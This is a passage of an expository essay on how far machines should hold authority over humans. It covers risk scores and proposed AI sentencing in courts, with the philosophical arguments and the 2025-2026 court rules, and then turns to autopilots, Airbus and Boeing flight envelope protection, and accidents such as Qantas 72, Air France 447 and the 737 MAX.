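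Pennsylvania's dispute was over sentencing itself. A 2010 law required the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk instrument to help judges choose appropriate sentences. The commission did not adopt one until 2019, after years of drafts and hostile public hearings, and it took effect in 2020. By then its role had shrunk to flagging cases with unusually high or low risk so that the judge could ask for more information about the defendant. It did not recommend a sentence.

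Laws differ in how much authority they give risk scores. In 2016, according to a survey by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Kentucky required judges to consider the results of a risk assessment, while other states only allowed it. Oklahoma required an assessment to determine who was eligible for punishment in the community. *Loomis* remains the leading American decision on whether a court may use a score calculated by a secret method. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Systems that assess the risk of reoffending on a broader basis are classed as high-risk under the Act, as are credit scoring systems.

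PATTERN, the American risk score with the most direct power over time in prison, is used after sentencing. Under the First Step Act of 2018, the federal Bureau of Prisons uses it to place each prisoner in one of four risk levels. Eligible prisoners at the two lower levels can use credits from work and rehabilitation programmes to leave prison earlier. Those at the two higher levels can earn credits but need the warden to approve a petition before they can use them. In the terms set out earlier, the score is binding unless overridden, so a prisoner it wrongly rates as dangerous stays in prison longer unless the warden overrides it.

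## Whether accuracy could settle who should pass sentence

Much of the opposition to risk scores in court would fade if the scores were right more often. Any remaining objections would have to apply even to a hypothetical machine that reads the same file as a judge, takes in the same pleas and gives written reasons for its sentence. In blind comparisons, a panel of experienced judges would always prefer this machine's sentences to those of human colleagues. The American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a similar test in his 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots*, arguing that people should judge such a machine by the quality of its decisions, whether or not it thinks as a human does.

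### What the panel would have shown

No later outcome can show whether a burglar deserved five years in prison, so a sentence has to be checked against the panel's opinion, and judges' opinions about sentences differ widely. In a 1974 study, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 American federal judges identical case files. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine.

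When judges are that far apart, a machine can win a panel's vote without any understanding of what offenders deserve. Suppose five panel members favour 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 years for the same offence, and each prefers whichever proposed sentence is closer to their own. The machine proposes 5. If the human judge proposes 8, four of the five prefer the machine's sentence, and if the human proposes 4, three do. No other number can win a majority against the middle one, so a machine that predicts the panel's middle opinion will never lose a vote. Early mortgage systems could similarly copy underwriters without any evidence about who would repay.

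If the whole profession is too harsh on some kind of offender, the machine will be too, and the panel will approve. The panel's preference would still show that the machine reliably gives sentences that judges endorse on reflection, which the 50 federal judges did not manage individually.

The panel also has to remain able to tell good sentences from bad, and it might lose that ability in the twenty years after the machine is introduced. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned in November 2026 that if machines take over judges' research, analysis and writing, the judges' "critical faculties will atrophy", according to Hilborne's *Sales* (2026).

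Some people would say that accuracy doesn't matter unless the public accepts the machine. Forbes India's *India's AI court regulations put judicial accountability first* argues that legitimacy, rather than accuracy alone, allows an institution to adopt a new tool. But public acceptance can change. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), predicted that litigants would come to trust machine-made decisions once these proved at least as reliable as human ones. An objection of principle has to hold even if everyone accepts the machine, and four arguments are meant to do that.

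### Condemnation

A parking ticket and a criminal fine can cost the same, but only the fine brands what the person did as a wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made this difference central to his account of punishment in the 1960s. Applied to the machine, the argument runs:

1. A criminal sentence condemns the offender, and its severity expresses how serious the wrong was.
2. To condemn someone is to hold a view of their conduct, which only people, alone or acting together, can do.
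3. The machine produces a term of years and some text, but holds no view.
4. A sentence that comes only from the machine therefore condemns nobody, even if its length is exactly what the offender deserves.

This machine could weigh harm, motive and remorse as a judge does, so it avoids the common objection that risk scores measure how dangerous offenders are and ignore what they deserve. The dispute is about the second premise.

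A critic can say that the state, not the judge, condemns the offender, and that the judge's own view doesn't matter. In England a murder conviction carries a mandatory life sentence. A judge who thinks this too harsh for a man who killed his dying wife at her request must still pass the sentence, and it condemns him anyway. If a sentence can condemn someone whatever the judge thinks of it, it is hard to see why a machine's lack of a view should matter, as long as the state adopts the sentence as its own.

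The reply is that Parliament judged how serious murder was when its members debated the crime and voted on the penalty. The commission that wrote the American sentencing grid also made a judgment about each row. Legislators who approve a sentencing machine are judging a procedure, and if nobody reads its output, nobody has considered how bad a particular burglary was.

This reply is a good one, but it does not establish the argument's conclusion. A judge who reads the machine's sentence, agrees with it and pronounces it has supplied the missing view of the offence. The condemnation argument therefore requires a person to endorse each sentence, but not to work it out. It also counts against some human judges, such as one who adopts the prosecutor's figure at the end of a two-minute hearing and has hardly formed a view of the offence.

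### The chance to persuade

American federal judges must let a defendant speak before they pass sentence. One explanation of the practice leads to a second argument against the machine:

1. Before a court takes away someone's liberty, it owes them a chance to argue against it, and reasons if the argument fails.
2. That chance is genuine only if whoever decides could have been persuaded.
3. To be persuaded is to see the force of a reason and change one's mind because of it, which a machine cannot do.
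4. A court that leaves the sentence to a machine therefore withholds something it owes.

A defender of the machine will dispute the third premise. If a woman's lawyer shows that she is the only carer for a disabled child, she needs that fact to shorten her sentence. With a machine, researchers can check whether it does by running the same file with and without the child, and then with an irrelevant change, such as a different name for the lawyer. Nobody can run this test on a judge, who cannot unhear a plea and may have settled on a sentence before the hearing began.

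Those tests show that the machine's sentence changes in response to the right facts, but not that its written reasons explain the sentence. A program can produce a sentence by one process and a fluent justification by another. A judge who has to write reasons sometimes finds that they do not support the sentence she had in mind, and changes the sentence.

Courts do not always require that much of judges, however. In *Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018), a prisoner whose guideline range had fallen asked a judge to cut his sentence from 135 months to 108. The judge cut it to 114, using a printed form that certified he had considered the request. The US Supreme Court held that this was enough explanation. The prisoner's request was decided by someone he could have persuaded, but the form did not explain why he got 114 months instead of 108.

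Mandatory minimums fare worse. Federal law sets a floor of five years for dealing in 500 grams of cocaine, and with a few exceptions a judge cannot go below it, whatever the defendant says. A machine that took the disabled child into account would give the defendant more of a hearing. Opponents of mandatory minimums can accept the comparison and reject both, but supporters will find it hard to use this argument against the machine. The federal grid fares better, because a lawyer has room to argue and the judge may depart from it.

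The argument still supports requiring that a person with the power to change the sentence hear the defendant at some stage. It does not show that this must happen when the sentence is first set.

### Someone to answer for it

When a sentence is unjust, somebody should have to explain it and take the blame. The machine cannot take blame, and the officials who run it can truthfully say that they did not choose the sentence. If nothing else makes those officials responsible, nobody is accountable for the sentence.

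Some senior judges have said that judges remain responsible for errors that AI introduces. Sir Colin Birss, who leads on AI for the English judiciary, called it "obviously ridiculous" to imagine a judge apologising for a non-existent case and blaming the AI, as Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* reports. In February 2026, after a trial court had cited judgments invented by an AI tool, India's Supreme Court said that relying on such material was misconduct rather than an ordinary error of decision, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*.

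But judges answer for their decisions only in limited ways. In the Nevada case *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a state judge in federal court, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to rule in his case. Judges are immune from such suits for their judicial acts, so he argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act. In August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the claim because issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function, whatever produced the ruling. Volokh's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (Reason, 2026) points out that the man could still appeal in the state courts or seek disciplinary action.

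The decision did not approve of delegation. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that Navarro never decided whether the judge had used AI or whether judges may hand over their decisions. The result is defensible, since otherwise any losing party could sue by alleging that the judge had not really thought about the case. But it means a judge can be held to account only through appeal, discipline and public criticism, and never has to pay damages to the person she wronged.

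A court system could arrange much of that for a machine. It could hear appeals from the machine's sentences, publish its errors, withdraw it and compensate people it had wronged, which would be more than Phillips could get. But there would be no person who might have decided the case differently. The same is true of mandatory minimums, because the judge cannot go below the floor, although the legislators who set it answer to voters. Those legislators knew they were choosing five years, whereas people who adopt a sentencing machine choose a method without knowing what it will do in any given case. Responsibility can pass from judges to rule-makers when the rule-makers can see what they are deciding, as they can with a published grid but not with a language model that sets a new sentence for each case.

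### Judging one person by what others did

The last argument starts from the idea that what people deserve depends on what they themselves did and why. A statistic about a group describes what other people did, so lengthening a sentence because of it punishes one person for what others did. A machine that learned from past cases has only such statistics to go on, so it cannot treat a defendant as an individual.

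This argument fails at the step from learning to statistics. The imagined machine could base its sentence only on facts in the defendant's file. It learned from other cases how to weigh those facts, but so did the judge. A judge who believes that a man with a steady job will probably keep out of trouble is generalising about men with jobs. Her sample is also skewed, because the men she sees again are mostly those who got into more trouble.

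A better version of the argument distinguishes between kinds of facts, regardless of who uses them. An offender who planned a fraud for months did something that bears on how much blame he deserves. His age at first arrest matters mostly because of how other people first arrested at that age later behaved. A court can exclude this second kind of fact from sentencing whether a judge or a machine decides. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin justices let judges see a score based on such facts, with warnings.

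American law applies the ideal of individual treatment unevenly. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a mandatory death penalty because it treated defendants as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), it upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine, although the judge could not take into account that the defendant had no previous felony convictions. Sentencing grids are based on little more than the offence and the defendant's record, and a busy judge who gives every drunk driver the same sentence considers even less. The imagined machine could draw finer distinctions than any of these. This argument is therefore a better reason to limit the evidence a court may use than to keep the decision in human hands.

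### Having to decide and being able to review

People who say that sentencing must stay human may mean that a person must judge each case before any sentence takes effect, with the machine only advising. They may instead mean that the machine's sentence can take effect, as long as a defendant who objects can have a person review the case and override the sentence.

If a machine passed 10,000 sentences and 600 defendants appealed, the other 9,400 would serve sentences that no human being had considered. The condemnation argument rules this out, because no person would be condemning those defendants. Defendants could still have a chance to persuade someone, provided the reviewer considered the case afresh, was free to substitute a different sentence, and did so before the defendant was halfway through a short one. Someone could also still be answerable if the reviewing court took responsibility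 for the sentences it left standing, though it would never have read thousands of them.

Hilborne reports Lord Sales's suggestion that in some civil cases AI might act as a specialist first-instance decision-maker, subject to review by a human court. He cited case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which accepts decisions by specialist administrative bodies where courts supervise them properly. He had in mind planning, regulation and welfare, and perhaps low-value civil disputes. Parties might also agree to have a machine decide, because people can already waive parts of the right to a fair trial. "More serious criminal proceedings", he added, "are plainly a very different matter."

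The condemnation argument gives one reason for drawing the line there. A court that orders someone to pay a £400 debt does not denounce them, so it matters less whether anyone held a view of their conduct. The argument also explains why consent carries more weight in a civil dispute. Vos told an audience in Sydney that "consensual machine-made decisions are one thing, and non-consensual ones are quite another". He gave the example of eBay, which he said decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. A criminal defendant could perhaps give up the chance to persuade a judge, as defendants who plead guilty already give up a trial, but a sentence also expresses condemnation on behalf of the public, which the defendant cannot waive for everyone else.

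Review is also hard to guarantee. Vos warned that a judge with 1,000 machine decisions to approve would end up approving them, and people who are supposed to decide for themselves show the same tendency. Lord Sales's worry about skill applies more strongly to reviewers, who would have to find faults in sentences without ever having drafted any. He proposes training some lawyers and judges without AI, at considerable expense, so that somebody can still check.

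### The line in court rules, 2025 and 2026

In England and Wales the official texts have so far required a person to decide. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges that wrong answers "are not infrequent" and that language models often lean on American law. Better models would weaken both reasons for caution. The position statement that Birss issued in October 2026 sets a limit that does not depend on accuracy. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes its rule that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case". The responsible judge must also review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. The judiciary has tried out AI for tasks such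 as transcription, summaries and chronologies.

India's Supreme Court went further in June 2026, when it published draft rules for every court and tribunal in the country. *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would bar any judgment or finding that rests solely on AI output, and would require judges to treat anything a system produces on sentencing as advice and evaluate it independently. An official who made a harmful decision with AI's help could not plead that the system was opaque or had invented its facts. The draft would also ban risk scoring, including for bail, reoffending and the credibility of witnesses, and no authority could relax the ban, so Indian courts could not use COMPAS as Wisconsin's courts may.

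The draft regulations conflate deciding a case with reviewing an AI output. They define "human-in-the-loop" as mandatory human review with final authority resting with a person, but a person can review an output without having formed a view of the case. A separate requirement of independent evaluation closes most of that gap for sentencing. The responsible officer may also set aside the duty to verify AI output by recording reasons in writing. The output would still be only advice, but a judge could follow it unchecked. India's Chief Justice was still describing the regulations as a draft on 1 October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026).

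Kerala's High Court adopted India's first court policy on AI in July 2025, and Gujarat's followed in April 2026. The Indian Express' *Gujarat High Court issues AI policy* reports that Gujarat's policy bars AI from deciding bail and sentencing, weighing evidence and drafting the substance of an order, though a judge may use it to tidy the language. Hindustan Times quotes the policy's reason, that adjudication "belongs exclusively to the domain of the human mind", an objection that no improvement in the software would meet.

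Other countries have experimented with software that prepares text for judges. A Frankfurt court tested Frauke, a program that helps judges assemble rulings on air-passenger claims from standard passages. Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, announced in 2023 that it was developing a language model to draft judgments in routine criminal cases such as drunk driving. Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that the country had any project to create a robot judge for small claims, although Estonia is often cited as having one.

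Under a rule that a person must decide, a judge may use a drafting tool only if she forms her own view of the case apart from the draft. A judge who decides the result and then has software write it up clearly does. One who starts from a finished draft, as the drunk-driving model would allow, may be closer to reviewing than deciding, and her signature doesn't show which she did. American practice is less clear. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the law professor Harry Surden told a Stanford conference that more than 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once in their work. That figure does not distinguish judges who used it to check a citation from those who used it to reach a result.

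## Autopilots and flight envelope protection: authority within fixed limits

On Airbus airliners with electronic controls, the software has final authority over a few limits that engineers set in advance, such as how steeply the aircraft may bank, and the pilot decides everything else. Court rules on AI, by contrast, mostly leave the final decision to a person.

An autopilot has no authority of this kind. The crew selects an altitude, a heading or a route, and the autopilot moves the controls to follow it, even if the selection is a mistake. A pilot who dislikes the result presses a button and flies by hand. Envelope protection works while the pilot is flying. It compares the pilot's command with the aircraft's safe limits, known as the envelope, and at the edge it carries out only part of the command. The disagreement test therefore applies to envelope protection but hardly to an autopilot,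 which produces no verdict of its own. (A collision-avoidance system tells pilots to climb or descend but usually leaves them to do it.)

### Landing in fog

An autopilot comes closest to having authority during an automatic landing. The aircraft follows two radio beams from the runway, one for direction and one for the angle of descent. At around 50 feet, a radio altimeter triggers the flare, raising the nose to soften the touchdown. In the densest fog, crews with suitable equipment may land without seeing the runway first, so they cannot check the landing by eye beforehand.

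Fog at British airports gave the country's engineers a reason to develop automatic landing early, and in June 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. The British regulator wanted automatic landings to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, about a tenth of the rate for manual landings. Engineers could not fly enough test landings to demonstrate a rate that low, so they calculated it from the failure rates of the system's parts.

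If one channel (a set of sensors, a computer and a motor) fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails in the last 30 seconds of a flight is 1 in 120,000, which is far too high. With three channels running together, as on the Trident, two that agree can override a faulty third and finish the landing. The system then fails only if two channels break down in the same 30 seconds, a chance of about 1 in 5 billion.

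Other aircraft use two channels, each with a monitor that repeats its calculations. If a channel's results differ from its monitor's, that channel switches itself off and the other completes the landing. An autopilot with one monitored channel can only disconnect when this happens, so the crew needs to see the runway in time to take over.

Manufacturers also have to show where the aircraft will touch down. They simulate large numbers of landings in different winds and check the simulation against real landings. The chance of landing less than 200 feet past the start of the runway, for example, has to be below one in a million. Airlines can then use the system in clear weather, when the pilots can check its performance.

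The calculation with three channels assumes that the channels fail independently. In November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was landing automatically at Munich when a departing aircraft disturbed the radio beam guiding it, and the 777 veered off the runway. Extra channels could not help because they were all following the same beam. In fog, controllers keep other aircraft clear of the beam, but the weather that day did not require it and the crew had not told the tower that they were landing automatically.

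### What the Airbus software will not do

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, replaced the control column with a small sidestick that sends electrical signals to computers. The computers move the control surfaces, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. Airbus calls the rules that turn stick movements into control movements "laws". All the protections work in normal law, which applies unless something has failed.

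| Limit | What happens when the pilot keeps pushing against it |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Full back stick gives the largest angle the software allows, which is below the stall |
| Bank | The roll stops at 67°, and above 33° the aircraft rolls back to 33° if the pilot lets go |
| Load factor (the force of a manoeuvre in multiples of gravity) | It stays between −1 and 2.5 with the flaps up, and between 0 and 2 with them down |
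| Pitch | The nose goes no higher than 30° above the horizon and no lower than 15° below it |
| Speed | Just above the maximum operating speed the nose rises, and the pilot gradually loses the ability to hold it down |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the airflow separates from the wing and the aircraft stalls. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle by turning with the airflow.

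The NTSB's report on the Hudson River ditching, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), describes how the A320 limits its angle of attack. Below a first threshold angle, the pilot pulls the stick back to command a tighter pull-up. Above it, the stick's position selects a particular angle of attack. On the Hudson flight, with the flaps partly extended, the first threshold was 14.5° and the maximum was 17.5°, so holding the stick halfway back would have selected about 16°. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to the first threshold. An aircraft at the maximum angle without enough engine power will descend, but it will not stall.

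### When the sensors disagree

A protection that acts on false measurements can be worse than none, so Airbus designed the computers to give up authority when the measurements conflict. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, explained the A330's method in its 2012 report on Air France 447. The computers receive three airspeeds and normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, they drop it and average the other two. If those two then diverge, they reject both. The speeds in this table are invented.

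| Three measured speeds (knots) | Speed the computers use | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 270, 272, 274 | 272 | Normal |
| 97, 270, 272 | 271 | Normal |
| 97, 150, 272 | None | Alternate |
| 100, 102, 272 | 101 | Normal, even if 272 is the true speed |

A separate check switches the aircraft to alternate law if the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. It would catch two sensors that fail together suddenly, but not two that drift slowly.

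In alternate law, pitch handling stays much the same, but there are fewer protections, and a stall warning replaces the limit on angle of attack. In direct law, the stick moves the control surfaces directly and there are no protections. This arrangement sensibly reduces the machine's authority when the evidence for its judgments weakens, but it also returns full control to pilots when something has already gone wrong.

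### Limits a pilot can push through

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995 with protections that pilots can override by force. If a pilot banks beyond about 35°, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by turning it harder. Near a stall, the control column becomes harder to pull back. The two pilots' controls are linked, so each can feel what the other is doing, whereas Airbus sidesticks move separately. A Boeing limit is binding unless overridden, while an Airbus limit is final as long as normal law is active, although the crew can shut down the equipment that normal law depends on.

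The main argument for Airbus's design is that it helps in emergencies that leave no time for careful flying. A pilot who suddenly sees a hill ahead can pull the stick to its stop and get close to the best climb the aircraft can manage. Without a hard limit, the pilot has to find the best climb by feel and hold it while frightened.

Boeing's defenders argue that engineers cannot foresee every emergency and that a pilot may rightly prefer damaging the aircraft to hitting the ground. They often cite a China Airlines 747 that rolled over in February 1985 after an engine lost power and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, which damaged the tail, but everyone survived. The counterargument is that a bank-angle limit would probably have prevented the roll.

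Whether pilots should be able to override the limits depends on whether they more often need to exceed one or do so by mistake. According to Airbus's accident statistics, aircraft with envelope protection have far fewer loss-of-control accidents than the generation before them. But this group includes the 777, whose protections pilots can override, so the figures support having protections but provide little evidence on whether pilots should be able to override them.

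The Hudson ditching is the best-known case of a pilot pulling against an Airbus limit. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, hit geese just after it left LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, long before the crew would have reached that step in the checklist. The NTSB found that the aircraft would have dropped out of normal law if he had not.

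The aircraft was slow enough to activate angle-of-attack protection from 150 feet down to the water. In the last 50 feet Sullenberger pulled the stick fully back to soften the landing, but another software feature damped his command. The aircraft hit the water at an angle of attack of 13° to 14°, below the 17.5° limit. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

The FAA's account, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, says that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB judged the software more favorably, finding that the aircraft delivered the most performance available at that weight and configuration, and that the captain could pull fully back without any risk of stalling. The accounts are compatible because the software both withheld about 3.5° of angle of attack and ensured that a small error at 50 feet would not stall the aircraft.

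A hand-flown landing would probably not have been much softer. The aircraft came down at 3.4° below the horizontal, while Airbus's ditching criteria were based on 0.5°. In a simulator, pilots who knew they were about to ditch came down at between 1.5° and 3.6° in 11 of 12 usable attempts. The investigators recommended telling pilots about the damping, because Airbus's training did not, but they did not recommend removing it.

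### One faulty unit on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false values. Two minutes later the nose dropped sharply. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes after the first drop, the nose dropped again, less steeply. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian investigators' report, ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011).

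Airbus designed the A330's flight computers to average angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 rather than take the middle of all three readings. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, so when the aircraft flies slightly sideways they can both be wrong in the same way, which would make the middle reading wrong too. If sensor 1 or 2 jumped far from the middle reading, the computers ignored it and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted one new sample without comparing it with the other readings.

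Two brief spikes from the same unit, 1.2 seconds apart, could get past this check. On Qantas 72 the spikes were 50.6°. If the true angle was about 2°, the average would have been about 26°, well beyond the stall. The protection pushed the nose down, a second function that reacts to high angles did the same, and the computers added the two commands. An average above 30° would have switched the aircraft to alternate law and disabled the angle-of-attack protection.

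Each computer checks itself by running the calculation in two separate channels, with software written by different teams. But both teams worked from the same faulty specification, so both channels could produce the same wrong answer.

### Two frozen sensors

While designing the A330, Airbus considered whether two angle-of-attack readings could be wrong at the same time. It judged this extremely improbable because it would require simultaneous failures in two air data units or their related components.

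Seven weeks after Qantas 72, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered the angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier. The water froze at altitude, and two of the three vanes stuck. The crew, who were testing the aircraft before its return to its owner, later slowed it at low altitude to check that its stall protection worked. The protection failed and the aircraft stalled.

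Frozen sensors can also trigger the protection when the aircraft is flying normally. On 5 November 2014, two sensors froze at about 4.5° on Lufthansa 1829, an A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The reading was harmless at first, but the threshold for the protection falls as the aircraft gets faster, and it had dropped to 4.2° by the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. According to BFU (2015), the German investigators' interim report, the protection became active immediately and lowered the nose. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, because its readings differed from those of the other two.

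The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. For most of the next hour he had to keep the stick more than halfway back to hold that height. Technicians on the ground exchanged messages with the crew, worked out from the sensor values that two vanes had probably frozen, and suggested switching off air data units. When the crew switched one off, the aircraft went into alternate law and flew normally.

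Airbus warned other operators in December that in such a case even full back stick might not stop the descent. The maximum permitted angle falls as the aircraft speeds up, and once it is below the frozen reading, the computers will keep lowering the nose. Airbus told crews to override this hard limit by switching off two of the three air data units, and the European regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day.

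### Air France 447

Air France 447, an A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in the early hours of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. One recorded speed fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft went into alternate law, a control mode without full flight envelope protection. There was good reason for this change, because the airspeed readings were no longer reliable.

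The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. A continuous stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but he mostly kept pulling back. The aircraft stalled, fell and hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and in alternate law the aircraft would have held nearly level flight without any pull on the stick. The BEA thought that the co-pilot may have shared a "common belief that the aeroplane could not stall", which is true in normal law. His colleague had read out the change to alternate law, but the co-pilot may not have grasped what it meant. If he still thought a stall was impossible, the stall warning would have looked like another false alarm.

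The warning became misleading. Below 60 knots the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was most deeply stalled. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

Both co-pilots had practised stalls only at lower altitude and in exercises where they expected the warning. They had hardly any chance to fly by hand at cruising height, because the autopilot normally flies the aircraft there. The aircraft therefore returned control to pilots with little practice, in a situation that the protections normally prevented.

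### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases a false angle-of-attack reading activated software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled near the stall. Regulations require aircraft to be designed so that the pilot has to pull harder as the angle of attack increases, and MCAS was meant to preserve that feel.

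MCAS acted when the flaps were up, a pilot was flying by hand and the angle of attack was too high. It tilted the horizontal tail by up to 2.5° over about nine seconds to push the nose down. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight. If the pilots corrected the tail with a switch on the control wheel, MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switch. On Lion Air 610 it acted again more than twenty times, until the crew could no longer hold the nose up.

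Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. It expected pilots who saw the tail moving on its own to cut power to the motor within seconds, as they would for an older fault. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed cut the power and landed safely, but did not record in the log that they had cut it. The Ethiopian crew, who knew about MCAS from the bulletin Boeing issued after the first crash, also cut the power. They could not turn the tail back by hand against the force of the air, and they apparently switched the motor back on.

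Airbus's envelope protection limits the pilot's own commands and leaves everything short of the limit to the pilot, whereas MCAS made movements that nobody had commanded. Repeated movements could add up until the pilot could no longer counteract them. Airbus computers compare three sensors and can switch to a simpler control law when the readings conflict. MCAS relied on one sensor and did not use the second, which was giving a normal reading. MAX pilots nominally had more authority than Airbus pilots because they could disable the system with two switches, but the Lion Air crew did not know the system existed.

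Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5° or more. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and it can no longer overpower the pilot's pull on the column. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020.

### Certification and incident reports

To certify a flight control system, regulators limit how often a failure may happen based on how severe it would be. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A hazardous failure, which could seriously injure a few people, must happen less than once in ten million flight hours.

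The ATSB classed the Qantas 72 failure as hazardous and judged its rate to be within the permitted range, because it had happened once in 28 million hours on A330s and A340s. One event is too few to establish this. If the true rate were exactly one in ten million hours, the fleet would still have had a 23% chance of seeing at most one such event in that time. Evidence for the billion-hour standard is even harder to get, since the two types had taken about fifteen years to fly 28 million hours.

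Manufacturers therefore have to calculate the figures in advance, using assumptions about independent failures and pilots' reactions. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight two classes below catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond promptly. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Similarly, the NTSB found that A320 certification had checked whether the aircraft's systems responded correctly in the ditching procedure, but not whether pilots could achieve the required touchdown.

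Reports from actual flights can correct such assumptions. They probably also helped envelope protection gain acceptance after a poor start. In June 1988 a new A320 flew into trees at an air show in Habsheim, France, killing three people, and the captain blamed the aircraft. Investigators found that he had flown too low and too slowly and applied power too late.

Everyday evidence for the protections comes from less dramatic incidents. In July 2012 the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice they were losing speed, and the angle-of-attack protection activated. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) records no damage. Accident statistics leave out such flights, so the benefits are visible only if airlines report incidents and investigators study them.

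Reports do not always lead to a correction in time. The faulty unit on Qantas 72 had produced the same kind of spikes on the same aircraft in 2006. Before Air France 447, other crews had lost their airspeed readings in flight, and many later said they had doubted the stall warning. The Lufthansa incident, however, led to a mandatory procedure within five weeks, before anyone had died from that type of failure.

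### Fewer pilots, 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, and the crew diverted to Tampa, where several passengers went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight control computers running a recent software version. At the end of November it told airlines to change the software or hardware on about 6,000 aircraft before their next normal flights. In 2011 the ATSB had named particle strikes on electronics as a continuing risk, though it could not establish whether one had triggered the fault on Qantas 72.

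Garmin's emergency Autoland, first certified in 2020, can take over the whole flight of a small aircraft. It starts when someone presses a button or when the aircraft detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It then picks a suitable airport, broadcasts its plan, lands and stops the engines. It stays in control unless a pilot disconnects it, which is possible at any time. On 20 December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure, which Garmin described as its first use from start to finish in a real emergency. The two pilots were conscious, and the operator said they had chosen to leave the system in control.

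Airliners still have two pilots at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one alone during the cruise while the other rests, which would save the cost of relief pilots on long flights. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in June 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as flying with two. The risks it listed included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking, and the time a resting pilot needs to wake up and understand a problem. On Air France 447, the captain was on a rest break when the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft had stalled by the time he returned about a minute and a half later.

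## Who decides when human and machine disagree

When two airliners come too close, a pilot may get one order from an air traffic controller and the opposite order from an onboard computer, with no time to work out which is better. In 2002 the international rules were unclear about which to follow, and two planes collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed its computer.

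### Opposite manoeuvres

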